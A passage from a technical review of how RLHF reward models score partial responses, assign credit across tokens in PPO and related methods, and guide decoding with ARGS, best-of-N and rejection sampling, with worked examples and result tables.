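| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 60.1% | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 3.0 | 3.7 |

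With about 8,000 test pairs, random guessing would land within roughly one point of 50% most of the time. The two largest models are clearly better than that, so their scores in the middle of a response carry some information about quality, even though they weren't trained to score partial responses. The other five are close to chance. Accuracy on complete responses doesn't reliably predict accuracy on partial ones. The Llama model is almost as accurate as the 14B Qwen model at the end of a response but nine points worse in the middle.

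The Llama model's score typically changes by about 3 points from one token to the next. Between two complete responses, a 3-point difference would mean a 95% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred. Nikulkov observes that most tokens in a typical response are filler with little effect on its quality, so jumps this large at ordinary words cannot reflect real changes in the answer. When he repeated the plain Llama training in a separate set of experiments, accuracy on complete responses was again 92.6%, but middle-token accuracy was 53.4% instead of 51.1%. We would expect such a difference if the loss constrains the final score and leaves the middle scores to chance, but two runs are too few to establish this.

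In these data, the first half of a response contains enough information to predict the winner. Trained with his modified loss, the same 32B base model picked the preferred response from the first halves 88.9% of the time. The information was available to the ordinary model too, but its score did not reflect it.

Rashid and colleagues compared a reward model's scores with human judgments of partial and whole summaries. They divided 40 pairs of human-written summaries of Reddit posts into four groups, cut three groups to 25%, 50% and 75% of their length, and left the fourth whole. Two people chose which summary in each pair looked more promising to complete, and the team dropped ties. The reward model, which was trained on full summaries, agreed with the people 50%, 43% and 50% of the time on the cut summaries, and 80% of the time on the whole ones.

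This fits Nikulkov's results but adds little support for them. Each group had only ten pairs, so one or two different choices would have changed a figure by ten points or more. Rashid and colleagues also don't report how often the two people agreed about cut summaries. If people can hardly tell which of two summary fragments is more promising, even an excellent scorer would agree with them only about half the time.

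### Studies that find a signal in partial scores

Other experiments are more favourable to scoring partial responses. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) steer a language model by generating several candidates for each block of 32 tokens and keeping the one with the highest reward. To check whether scores of incomplete text are useful, they compared the reward after each block with the reward at the end. They used responses of at most 128 tokens, which Llama 3.1 8B wrote to 50 random prompts from a dataset about helpful and harmless answers.

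The Pearson correlation between partial and final scores, which is 0 for unrelated quantities and 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship, rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the scores, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. If there are no ties, this means that the partial scores put 71% of all pairs in the same order as the final scores after the first block, and 92% after the third.

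The paper calls its scorer a process reward model, but in this test it was a DeBERTa network with 304 million parameters, fine-tuned on human preference data. It is effectively a trajectory-level reward model, so the result is relevant to whether such models can score prefixes.

The correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because after three blocks of at most four, the partial response contains at least three quarters of the final text, and two scores of nearly the same text should be close. The cap of 128 tokens is also short for a chat answer. Any response that reached the cap was cut off, so its "final" score was also a score of unfinished text. The correlation of 0.51 after the first block is more informative. It means that first-block scores account for about a quarter of the variation in final scores.

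Several generation methods depend on this kind of relationship. In speculative rejection, which Quamar and colleagues describe as related work, a program writes many candidates at once and drops the low-scoring ones along the way. This works well only if early scores rank candidates for the same prompt in roughly the right order. Cascade Reward Sampling (CARDS), by Li and colleagues (2024), uses the language model's uncertainty to divide the response into semantically complete segments and scores the text at the segment boundaries. According to Quamar and colleagues, this produces better output than scoring arbitrary fragments but takes more computation. They found fixed blocks of 32 tokens good enough for their own method.

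Other evidence comes from training reward models on cut-off responses. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) shortened both responses in every training pair to the same percentage of their length and kept the original labels. They trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models from Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and tested them on RewardBench. With the Skywork dataset that Nikulkov used, accuracy was 75.9% after training on full responses, 75.9% with the first half, 76.4% with the first 40% and 69.9% with the first quarter. With a second dataset, cutting the responses in half raised accuracy from 66.0% to 72.2%, and accuracy was still 62.4% when only a third remained.

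Qi and colleagues conclude that much of the difference between good and bad responses lies near the beginning. In one of their examples, the question is whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, and the wrong answer has its error in the first sentence and a justification for it in the next two. They also fine-tuned a language model directly on preference pairs and found that it differed from the reference model mostly in the early tokens of its responses.

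They see this as both a warning and an opportunity, since a model that learns from openings may do well on benchmarks while drifting away from what people want from a whole answer. There are other reasons for caution. The model's 76% on RewardBench is low, and a stronger model might make better use of the second half. Cutting both responses by the same percentage also keeps the longer one longer, so a model that relies on length would be just as accurate after the cut.

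Nikulkov trained on complete responses and tested on first halves. Qi and colleagues did the reverse, training on first halves and testing on a benchmark of complete responses. If, as their result suggests, the first halves of the Skywork pairs are enough to train a reward model, a lack of information in those halves cannot explain the near-random scores of Nikulkov's ordinary models.

### What might explain the conflict

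Nikulkov's chance-level results still need to be reconciled with the correlations Quamar and colleagues found. The experiments differ in many ways, and neither paper varies these factors one at a time, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

Part of the correlation may come from differences between prompts, because Quamar and colleagues appear to have pooled responses to different prompts. The score of every response to a prompt includes the offset c(x), and the partial scores probably include something similar. If a harmless question about cooking raises both the partial and the final score, and a request for help with a crime lowers both, the two scores will correlate even if the partial score is useless for comparing answers to the same question. For example, suppose the offset varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, and the partial and final scores each add an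 independent random part with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is then 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, although the partial score cannot show which answer to a prompt is better. Nikulkov's test compares two responses to one prompt, so a shared offset cannot inflate its result.

Pooling can't be the whole explanation, because the search method of Quamar and colleagues also compares candidates for one prompt. With the same total budget, they spent most of the samples on the early blocks in some runs and on the late blocks in others. GPT-4.1 judged whether the results were more harmless than the language model's ordinary responses. For Llama 3.1 8B on the dataset used for the correlations, the early-heavy schedules won 78% of these comparisons on average and the late-heavy ones 72%. Early-heavy schedules did better on average for seven of the eight language models tested. If the reward after 32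 tokens were noise, the extra samples in the first block would have been wasted.

Harmlessness may be unusually easy to judge from a partial response. For example, an answer to a request for help with hacking often begins by either refusing or complying, and 32 tokens are enough to tell which. A summary or a calculation, however, can go wrong at any point. The Skywork pairs are more varied, but models trained on only their first halves still succeed, which shows that these pairs also often contain an early signal.

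The type of network probably also matters. An encoder's software normally adds the same markers around any text, finished or not, and reads the score from the same position. When an encoder scores half a response, it therefore uses its head as it was trained to, but on a shorter text. The result can be understood as an estimate of how good the fragment would be as a complete answer. This differs from how good the answer will become, but the two are close for a refusal or an insult. Nikulkov, in contrast, took the output of a causal model at a middle token, where the loss had never used the head's output.

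If this explanation is right, adding an end-of-sequence token to the fragment should make a causal model's score less erratic, because the head would again receive the kind of state it was trained on. But the model may then penalize the fragment for being incomplete, since "The capital of Australia is" followed by an end token is a bad answer. When a program compares two fragments, this penalty cancels only if both look equally unfinished. A fragment that happens to end at a full stop could score higher than a better one that stops mid-sentence.

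This would also explain why semantic boundaries help in CARDS. A text that ends with a complete sentence resembles the finished responses in the training data more closely than one that stops after "the". But a complete first sentence may still be a poor answer to a question that needs a page.

There is weak evidence against giving the encoder too much credit. Rashid and colleagues used DeBERTa, an encoder, as the reward model in their summarisation experiments. If they also used it in their comparison with human opinion, then an encoder performed at chance on cut-off summaries too, but they tested only ten pairs per length.

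Finally, the studies measure success differently. Quamar and colleagues' correlations measure how well a partial score predicts the same model's final score, while Nikulkov's accuracy measures how well it predicts the label in the dataset. A reward model that scores polite openings highly would do so after both 32 and 128 tokens, which raises the correlation whether or not politeness made the answer better.

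A single experiment could separate most of these factors. Researchers would sample many responses to each prompt and score them at several points, both at sentence boundaries and elsewhere, with and without an end token, using both an encoder and a causal model. They would then compute the correlations within each prompt. Until somebody does this, a developer who wants to use partial scores has to test their own reward model on their own task, even if the model is highly accurate on complete responses.

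### How much a half-finished response can settle

Even a perfect scorer could not always predict the result from a prefix. If two responses both begin "The capital of Australia is", any scorer must give those prefixes the same score, even if one response ends correctly and the other does not. How often the rest of a response still matters depends on the task and on the language model that writes the rest.

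Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, measured this on math problems whose answers a program can check. They had two 7-billion-parameter language models each write one solution to every problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They cut each solution at 50% and at 75% of its length, sampled 32 new endings from each cut, and counted how many reached the right answer. The fraction of correct endings estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem from that point.

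| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a success rate of at least 80% from the half-length prefix | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| The same from the three-quarter prefix | 82.2% | 84.4% |
| Correct solutions whose success rate was still below 80% at half length | 16.9% | 18.9% |
| The same at three quarters | 7.1% | 8.6% |

Hwang and Kim call the cases in the last two rows "late recovery". Most solutions that end correctly are already on course halfway through, and more than nine in ten are by the three-quarter mark. A scorer given these success rates could therefore predict many outcomes long before the end.

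The figures overstate how much the prefix contributes, because some problems are easy. In the same paper, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 82.5% of the MATH-500 problems before any further training. On many of them its success rate probably exceeds 80% from the start, so a high rate at the halfway point is weak evidence of the first half's quality. To isolate the effect of the prefix, one would have to subtract the model's success rate when it is given only the problem.

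The classification also depends on the threshold. A prefix from which 25 of 32 endings succeed (78%) counts as undecided, although it is clearly promising. Late recovery also leaves out solutions that look sound at the halfway point and then fail.

Mathematics differs from most of the tasks for which people train reward models on preferences, but the results still show a limit to what better scoring could achieve. With these two models, even a program that knew the exact success rate of every prefix would discard about one correct solution in six if it dropped every solution whose success rate was below 80% at the halfway point.

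## Reinforcement learning with a single score at the end

Standard RLHF scores only finished responses, so the training algorithm must adjust several hundred token choices using just one number. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which tokens contributed to that score.

### How one score reaches every token

PPO expects a reward after every token. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, write out the rewards that open-source implementations use. For token t of a response of n tokens,

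rewardₜ = −β · log( π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ), plus r(x, y) if t = n

Each token gets its own KL penalty, but only the last token also gets the reward model's score. With β = 0.1, a token that is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference model gets a penalty of 0.07 points. The penalty does not show which tokens made the response good.

The algorithm then moves the policy's parameters in the direction

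sum over t of Aₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The weight Aₜ is called the advantage. A positive advantage makes the token more probable after the same prefix, and a negative one makes it less probable. PPO also limits each change. With a typical setting, it stops reinforcing a token once the token's probability is 1.2 times what it was when the policy wrote the response.

The simplest choice is to give every token in a response the same weight, the score minus a baseline such as the average score for that prompt. Suppose the policy writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra" half the time, which scores 1.2, and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" the other half, which scores 0.4. The baseline is 0.8. The word "is" gets a weight of 0.4 in the first response and −0.4 in the second, and over many responses these cancel. "Canberra" always gets 0.4 and "Sydney" always gets −0.4, so training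 makes "Canberra" more probable using only the scores of complete responses.

Separating one token's effect on the score from the effects of the others takes many responses, and more when the responses are long. Suppose each of n tokens independently adds a random amount of the same typical size to the score. The weight on one token then includes its own contribution and those of the n − 1 others, whose sum has a standard deviation √(n − 1) times as large. The noise is about ten times the signal for 100 tokens and twenty times for 400. Averaging over N responses reduces the noise by a factor of √N, so the number of responses needed for a given precision grows roughly in proportion to their length. These figures are only illustrative, because real tokens aren't independent and many hardly affect the score.

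### What a critic adds and what it costs

PPO reduces this noise with a critic, a second network that predicts the final score from a prefix. The critic learns alongside the policy from the policy's own responses and their scores, with every prefix as a training example. Its output for a prefix is therefore an estimate of the score the current policy will get if it continues from there, while the reward model's output for partial text has no definite meaning.

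Ignoring the KL penalty, suppose a four-token response scores 2.0 and the critic predicted 0.5, 0.7, 1.6 and 1.5 before each token in turn. The first token raised the prediction from 0.5 to 0.7, so it gets 0.2. The second gets 0.9, the third −0.1, and the last 0.5, the difference between the actual score and the last prediction. These add up to 1.5, the amount by which the score exceeded the critic's first prediction. A method with no critic and a baseline of 0.5 gives each token 1.5.

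Most PPO implementations use something in between, called generalised advantage estimation. It gives each token its own change in prediction plus all the later changes, with each later change multiplied by a factor λ for every token of distance. He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, put the usual λ between 0.9 and 0.95. For the example, the weights are:

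| Token | Prediction before it | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.39 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.26 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.6 | −0.1 | 0.38 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

At λ = 0.95, the weights are much closer to those for λ = 1 than to those for λ = 0, which relies on the critic's token-by-token estimates. Developers accept this because those estimates can be wrong, especially early in training, and with λ = 0 the policy would learn the critic's errors.

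The third token shows how the methods agree on average. Without a critic, its weight is 1.5, although it slightly lowered the expected score. If the critic's predictions are exact, responses that share the first two tokens score 1.6 on average, and those that also share the third score 1.5. Subtracting the baseline of 0.5 gives an average weight of 1.1 across all possible third tokens and 1.0 for this one. Because the probabilities of the next token must add up to one, a token's probability rises only if its weight is above average. This token's weight is 0.1 below average, which matches the weight of −0.1 it gets with the critic.

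The critic requires a lot of memory and compute. According to He and colleagues, it is typically as large as the policy, and PPO also needs a reward model and a reference model, although one model can serve as both reward model and critic. Hwang and Kim add that training the critic is often a major source of instability.

Training on long responses is also hard when the critic is new. An untrained critic predicts the same value for every prefix, so the only change in prediction comes at the last token. With λ = 0.95, a token 20 places before the end gets 36% of that change, and a token 100 places before the end gets 0.6%. Early tokens therefore get almost no training signal until the critic improves.

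In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews at set lengths, ranging from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. With a single final score, training became less stable as the reviews grew longer, and the model often learned a good policy and then lost it. The runs that succeeded did about as well as those with short reviews. When the researchers divided the same score equally among all the tokens, training stayed stable at every length. Equal shares contain no information about which tokens mattered, so the benefit must come from delivering the reward sooner. The researchers did not search extensively for settings that would have kept ordinary PPO stable.

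### Dividing the final score among the tokens

Chan and colleagues propose attention-based credit (ABC), which divides the score more selectively. These models are transformers, which build each token's internal state by mixing information from other tokens, and attention weights determine how much each one contributes. ABC takes the weights that the reward model's last layer uses at the final token, rescales them to add up to one over the response, and multiplies each by the score to get that token's share. The reward model computes these weights anyway, so the method adds almost no computation.

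On the film reviews, the average reward during training was 8.32 with ABC, 7.21 with a single final score and 6.60 with equal shares. In a dialogue task with a 7-billion-parameter model, it was 6.55 with ABC, 5.78 with a single final score and 6.44 with equal shares, so equal shares gave most of ABC's gain over the single score. On summaries, the three methods were too close to tell apart. A language-model judge preferred ABC's dialogue answers to those from ordinary PPO 69% of the time, but the team doesn't report the same comparison with equal shares.

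Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the final score. In a good response with one bad sentence, the bad sentence also gets a positive reward. *SCAR* (2025) calls attention a heuristic proxy for importance and instead uses Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory. They credit each segment of text with its average contribution when it is added to different combinations of the other segments. But computing that average requires scoring texts with segments missing, which brings back the problem of scoring incomplete text.

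### Why differences of prefix scores leave the best policy unchanged

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, a method first published as R3HF, take the numbers that an ordinary reward model returns at every token and turn them into token rewards by subtraction:

rewardₜ = r(x, y₁…yₜ) − r(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the reward model returns 0.3 for the prompt alone, then 2.3, −0.7 and 1.1 after the first three tokens, and 2.0 for the finished response. The token rewards are 2.0, −3.0, 1.8 and 0.9. Each middle score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels:

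(2.3 − 0.3) + (−0.7 − 2.3) + (1.1 + 0.7) + (2.0 − 1.1) = 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7

This is a telescoping sum, so the total would be 1.7 whatever the middle scores were. Every response to the prompt loses the same 0.3, so the arbitrary prefix scores that Theorem 1 allows don't change which policy is best.

This is a case of potential-based reward shaping. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that, for any function Φ of the state, called a potential, adding Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward does not change which policies are best. For text, the state is the prompt and the prefix. If one adds the differences to the final score, Φ must have the same value for all finished responses, or the total will include an extra term that depends on the response. RED avoids this by replacing the final score with the differences.

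The guarantee covers the best policy, not how fast training approaches it. If the prefix scores exactly predicted the final score, each token's reward would already be its advantage. If they are noise, the critic has to learn to cancel them. Scores from the ordinary reward models that Nikulkov tested typically changed by one to three points from one token to the next, so the critic may have a lot to cancel.

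The guarantee also fails if the sum stops telescoping. If an algorithm discounts later rewards by a factor γ per token, the reward must use γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). Clipping or rescaling individual token rewards leaves some of the middle scores in the total. If a response reaches the length limit before its end-of-sequence token, even the last score is for a partial response.

Chan and colleagues base their proof that ABC leaves the optimum unchanged on a potential that multiplies the final score by the attention accumulated so far. But the final score depends on tokens the policy has not yet written, so this potential is not a function of the prefix, and the theorem they rely on doesn't cover it. The token rewards can still add up to the right total, but PPO credits a token only with the rewards from that token onwards. If the score is split equally over 100 tokens, the last token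 gets a hundredth of any improvement it causes but incurs its full KL penalty, as if β were 100 times larger there.

Li and colleagues compared RED with ordinary PPO on a question-answering dataset called Nectar. GPT-4 judged the results against the supervised model from which training started:

| Base model | Reward, PPO | Reward, RED | Wins and losses, PPO | Wins and losses, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
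| LLaMA 7B | 1.455 | 3.475 | 33.5% and 31.5% | 59.5% and 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.965 | 5.625 | 38.0% and 25.5% | 44.5% and 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.155 | 4.504 | 28.5% and 22.0% | 33.5% and 28.5% |

RED raised the reward every time, but GPT-4's evaluations showed a clear improvement only with the oldest model. With the other two, RED had more wins and more losses against the supervised model than PPO did, and its net lead was about the same. ABC did worse than plain PPO in these tests, with a reward of −0.428 on LLaMA. This result contradicts Chan and colleagues' findings, though it comes from a paper that presents a competing method.

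The team also added random noise to each token's reward and adjusted the last reward to keep the total unchanged. Even when the noise was as large as the normal variation among a response's token rewards, training with them still beat training with a single final score, so the gain doesn't depend on crediting each token precisely. Part of the gain may come from subtracting the score of the prompt alone, which could remove some of the arbitrary offset between prompts. The noise test doesn't rule this out.

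### Rewards for sentences and segments

Single tokens often mean little by themselves, so other teams assign rewards to longer units. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, split each response into sentences and define a sentence's reward as the score after it minus the score before it. They then train on ordinary preference pairs with a weighted sum of these rewards as the response's score:

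r(x, y) = w₁(s₁ − s₀) + w₂(s₂ − s₁) + … + wₘ(sₘ − sₘ₋₁)

Here sᵢ is the score after sentence i. If every sentence in every response had the same weight, the sum would telescope and the loss would again constrain only the final score. The team therefore trains an attention mechanism to set the weights. In the total, sᵢ is now multiplied by wᵢ − wᵢ₊₁, so training changes sᵢ whenever neighbouring weights differ. With the same data and base model, this raised accuracy on RewardBench by 2.7 points over an ordinary reward model, and by 7.1 points on the benchmark's reasoning questions.

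The team then separated the effect of the better reward model from that of denser rewards. It trained policies with each reward model, using either one final score or a reward per sentence. The table gives win rates in percent against the starting model on AlpacaEval, with a language model as judge. The adjusted rates correct for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Reward model and signal | Win rate, 3B policy | Adjusted, 3B | Win rate, 8B policy | Adjusted, 8B |
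|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one final score | 71.6 | 56.0 | 69.3 | 59.7 |
| Ordinary, sentence differences | 54.9 | 57.9 | 68.8 | 65.0 |
| Sentence-level, one final score | 77.3 | 60.3 | 70.9 | 63.4 |
| Sentence-level, sentence rewards | 78.4 | 60.3 | 75.7 | 71.5 |

For the 3B policy, most of the improvement came from the better reward model, and sentence rewards added only about one point to the raw win rate and nothing to the adjusted one. For the 8B policy, sentence rewards added nearly five points to the raw win rate and eight to the adjusted one. This is the clearest evidence among these studies that denser rewards can help by themselves, but it comes from two policies trained with one reward model.

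By the telescoping argument, rewarding each sentence with the change in an ordinary reward model's score should not have changed the best policy. Yet the 3B policy's win rate fell by 17 points and its answers shrank to less than half their length. Qiu and colleagues conclude that an ordinary reward model gives inaccurate signals for sentences. The 8B results are less clear, since that policy's adjusted win rate rose by five points. Noisy prefix scores may have kept the smaller policy from getting near the optimum, or the rewards as implemented may not have telescoped exactly.

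*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts a new segment wherever the supervised language model is very uncertain about the next token, since tokens inside a phrase are easier to predict than the start of a new one. The Bradley-Terry loss compares the two responses' average segment rewards, while PPO later maximises their sum within a response.

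Adding 1 to every segment's reward raises both responses' averages by 1 and leaves the loss unchanged, but it adds 3 to the sum for a response with three segments and 10 for one with ten. Training on the preference labels therefore doesn't determine whether PPO will reward or punish extra segments. Yin and colleagues normalize each reward using the mean and standard deviation expected at its position in the response, so a typical segment's reward is about zero. They then divide the result evenly among the segment's tokens, because a segment can contain up to about twenty. They report competitive gains over both single final scores and token-level rewards on three chat benchmarks.

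### Token rewards from a language model trained on preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, and one can train π directly. Like the KL penalty, this reward splits into one term per token. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes a token's reward as β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the DPO model and its probability under the reference model. These rewards are more constrained than an ordinary reward model's prefix scores, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one after every prefix.

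Zhong and colleagues use this in reinforced token optimization (RTO), which trains a DPO model and then runs PPO with its token rewards. RTO beat ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. It matched PPO's performance using an eighth of the data and kept improving with more, while PPO levelled off early. But RTO changes both the source and the timing of the reward, so these comparisons can't establish which change helped.

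### The case for a single score

Many developers have instead dropped the critic. Three well-known methods, GRPO, RLOO and ReMax, treat the whole response as one action and give all of its tokens the same weight. They differ mainly in the baseline they subtract from the score. Suppose four responses to a prompt score 2.0, 0.5, 0.0 and −0.5. GRPO subtracts the group's average of 0.5 from the best score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each token in that response a weight of about 1.6. RLOO subtracts the average of the other three responses, which is 0, and gives each token 2.0. ReMax subtracts the score of a response written by always taking the most probable token. According to He and colleagues, the argument for RLOO is that people only judge complete responses, so partial responses have no true reward to model.

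He et al. go further and claim that these methods already learn from token-level rewards, even though nobody computes them. They assume that every token has a true but unknown reward and that the response's score is the sum of these rewards. The correct weight for a token in the update is then the sum of the rewards from that token onwards. Adding the earlier rewards to this weight doesn't change the average update, because they depend only on the prefix and so act as a baseline. The weight then equals the response's score, so on average the score alone gives the same update as the true token rewards would.

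For example, suppose the true rewards in a four-token response are 0.2, 0.9, −0.1 and 0.5. The correct weight for the third token is −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4. A method that uses only the total gives it 1.5, which is too high by 1.1, the sum of the first two rewards. Every possible third token after the same first two gets this excess, so the excess does not favour any of them.

The assumption that the score is a sum of token rewards is weak, because many sets of token rewards add up to the same complete scores, as in the proof of Theorem 1. The result of He and colleagues implies that the choice among these sets doesn't affect the average update, so the missing information about prefixes matters less for reinforcement learning than it seems to.

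However, the result assumes that the response's score is correct. If a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step and the score ignores that step, averaging over more responses will not penalise it. He and colleagues would include detected errors in the response's score, which works only if a program or a person labelling steps can detect them. The result is also exact only for an average over unlimited responses from the current policy. PPO reuses responses after the policy has changed and clips its updates, and an inaccurate critic introduces bias whenever λ is below 1.

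The largest gap is variance, because two methods can have the same average update while one needs many times more responses to estimate it. He and colleagues accept this and expect PPO, whose baseline changes with the prefix, to have an advantage over GRPO, RLOO and ReMax if its critic is good. They propose an algorithm, TRePO, that replaces the critic with extra rollouts from selected points in a response, but report no experiments with it. They also cite a comparison in which PPO solved 22.4% of a set of programming problems and iterative DPO 3.2%. This is weak support, because DPO differs from PPO in much more than its treatment of tokens.

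Li and colleagues compared ordinary PPO and RLOO more directly, on Nectar with LLaMA 7B. PPO reached a reward of 1.455 and RLOO reached −0.079. But GPT-4 preferred RLOO's answers to the supervised model's 36.0% of the time and PPO's 33.5% of the time, and both methods lost to the supervised model about equally often. The critic helped PPO raise its reward, but GPT-4 did not judge PPO's answers to be better than RLOO's.

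If He and colleagues are right, the main drawback of a single score is extra computing time. Developers need more responses for the same progress, and the extra computation grows with response length, so it matters most for long reasoning traces and agent runs. They can avoid some of it without token rewards. Hwang and Kim keep the same weight for every token but update the policy only on a prefix of each response, cut at a random point. If a token falls inside the prefix half the time, its update counts double when it does, so the average update stays the same. They report using much less computation and memory at similar accuracy, although the policy still has to finish every response to get its score.

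The averaging argument also applies only to training, where the algorithm can compare many finished responses. A program that has to choose the next token of one response, or decide whether to abandon it, needs a usable score for the unfinished text.

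## Guiding and stopping generation with a model that needs the whole response

Steering a frozen language model with a reward model avoids a costly training run, and the developer can switch to another reward model at any time.

### The distribution to aim for

Steering has the same target as RLHF with a KL penalty:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. To see why no policy does better, solve this formula for r(x, y) and put the result into the RLHF objective. For any policy π,

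E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only if π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the unique best policy.

The formula gives the probability of a complete response, but a program that writes text needs the probability of the next token. Let W(prefix) be the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over all the complete responses that the reference model might write from that prefix. Adding up π_opt over every response that starts with the prefix gives π_ref(prefix) · W(prefix) / Z(x). Dividing this quantity for the prefix with one more token v by the same quantity for the prefix alone gives

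π_opt(v | x, prefix) = π_ref(v | x, prefix) · W(prefix + v) / W(prefix)

Suppose β = 1 and the reference model chooses equally often between two next tokens. After the first, every continuation scores 1. After the second, half score 3 and half score −1. The average score is 1 in both cases, but W is 2.7 for the first token and 10.2 for the second, so the target distribution picks the second token 79% of the time. It can favour the second token because it will also favour the continuations that score 3 later.

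Rashid and colleagues note that computing this policy exactly is intractable. With GPT-2's vocabulary, 100 remaining tokens allow about 10⁴⁷⁰ continuations, and W averages over all of them. An estimate from a few sampled continuations is often poor. With β = 0.1, a continuation that scores one point above the rest counts 22,000 times as much as each of the others. If one continuation in a thousand scores that high, those continuations contribute 22 times as much to W as all the others, but a sample of 100 includes none of them nine times out of ten.

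### Scoring only complete responses

Best-of-N avoids scoring partial responses by generating N complete responses and keeping the one with the highest score. For responses of 128 tokens, best-of-16 takes 2,048 passes through the language model and 16 through the reward model. The responses do not depend on one another, so a computer with enough memory can generate them in parallel.

The method can only choose among the responses that the language model writes. If one response in a hundred is good, 16 attempts include a good one 15% of the time. A larger N makes a good response more likely but gives the reward model more chances to make a mistake. Singh and Chowdhury (2026) point out in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* that a single response with an anomalously high score is chosen over all the others.

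Rejection sampling, unlike best-of-N, samples from π_opt. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses it as the starting point for a new method. The program draws a complete response from the reference model and accepts it with probability exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest score any response can get. If it rejects the response, it draws another. In the example, with β = 1, it always accepts the Canberra answer (score 1.2) and accepts the Sydney answer (0.4) 45% of the time. If the reference model writes both equally often, 69% of the accepted answers say Canberra, as π_opt requires.

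The number of attempts can be very large. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the best possible score is four points above the average, the program generates about 33 complete responses for each one it accepts at β = 1, and about 400 at β = 0.5. Because r_max is unknown in advance, in practice a constant replaces it. A constant that is too low gives the best responses too little weight, and one that is too high wastes computation.

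### Scoring every prefix as if it were finished

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, apply the reward model at every token. The name stands for "alignment as reward-guided search". At each step, the language model proposes its k most probable next tokens. The program attaches each candidate v to the text so far, has the reward model score the result, and computes

score(v) = log π_ref(v | x, prefix) + w · r(x, prefix + v)

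It then takes the candidate with the highest score or samples one from a softmax over the scores. The weight w has the same role as 1/β. Each token requires one pass through the language model and k through the reward model, so generating 128 tokens with k = 10 requires 128 language model passes and 1,280 reward model passes. Both models can reuse their computations for earlier tokens, and the reward model can score the candidates in parallel. With a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, generation took only 1.9 times as long as without steering.

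If the reward model returned β · log W for each prefix, sampling by this rule with w = 1/β would reproduce the target distribution exactly, apart from the restriction to k candidates. ARGS instead uses an ordinary reward model's scores for unfinished text, which Theorem 1 leaves undetermined.

Rashid and colleagues' example of a reward model that scores every prefix as zero shows what can go wrong. Suppose the reference model begins with "Canberra." or "Sydney." equally often, then ends the response 90% of the time and adds another sentence 10% of the time. With β = 1 and the usual scores of 1.2 and 0.4 for the complete answers, the guided model still writes "Canberra" half the time.

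The reward has no effect until the end-of-sequence token is a candidate, so steering changes where the answers stop but not which city they name. After "Canberra.", ending the response scores 1.2 and continuing scores 0, which raises the odds of ending from 9:1 to 30:1. After "Sydney.", the odds rise from 9:1 to 13:1.

In this case, even the arbitrary offset between prompts does harm. Subtracting 5 from the score of every complete response to the prompt should change nothing, but the prefixes still score zero. As a result, the guided model now ends its answer after "Canberra." only 17% of the time and otherwise keeps writing. Adding 5 instead makes it stop at the first opportunity almost every time.

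Real reward models are not this extreme, and Khanov and colleagues' own results are positive. Using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and prompts about helpful and harmless answers, they raised the average reward by 19.6% over greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. They measured this with the same reward model that had steered the text, so the higher score does not show that the answers were better. GPT-4 rated ARGS's answers at least as good as the greedy ones 64.3% of the time, but only 54.3% of the time when compared with ordinary top-k sampling. Both figures count ties in favour of ARGS, so a method that changed nothing would also score above 50%.

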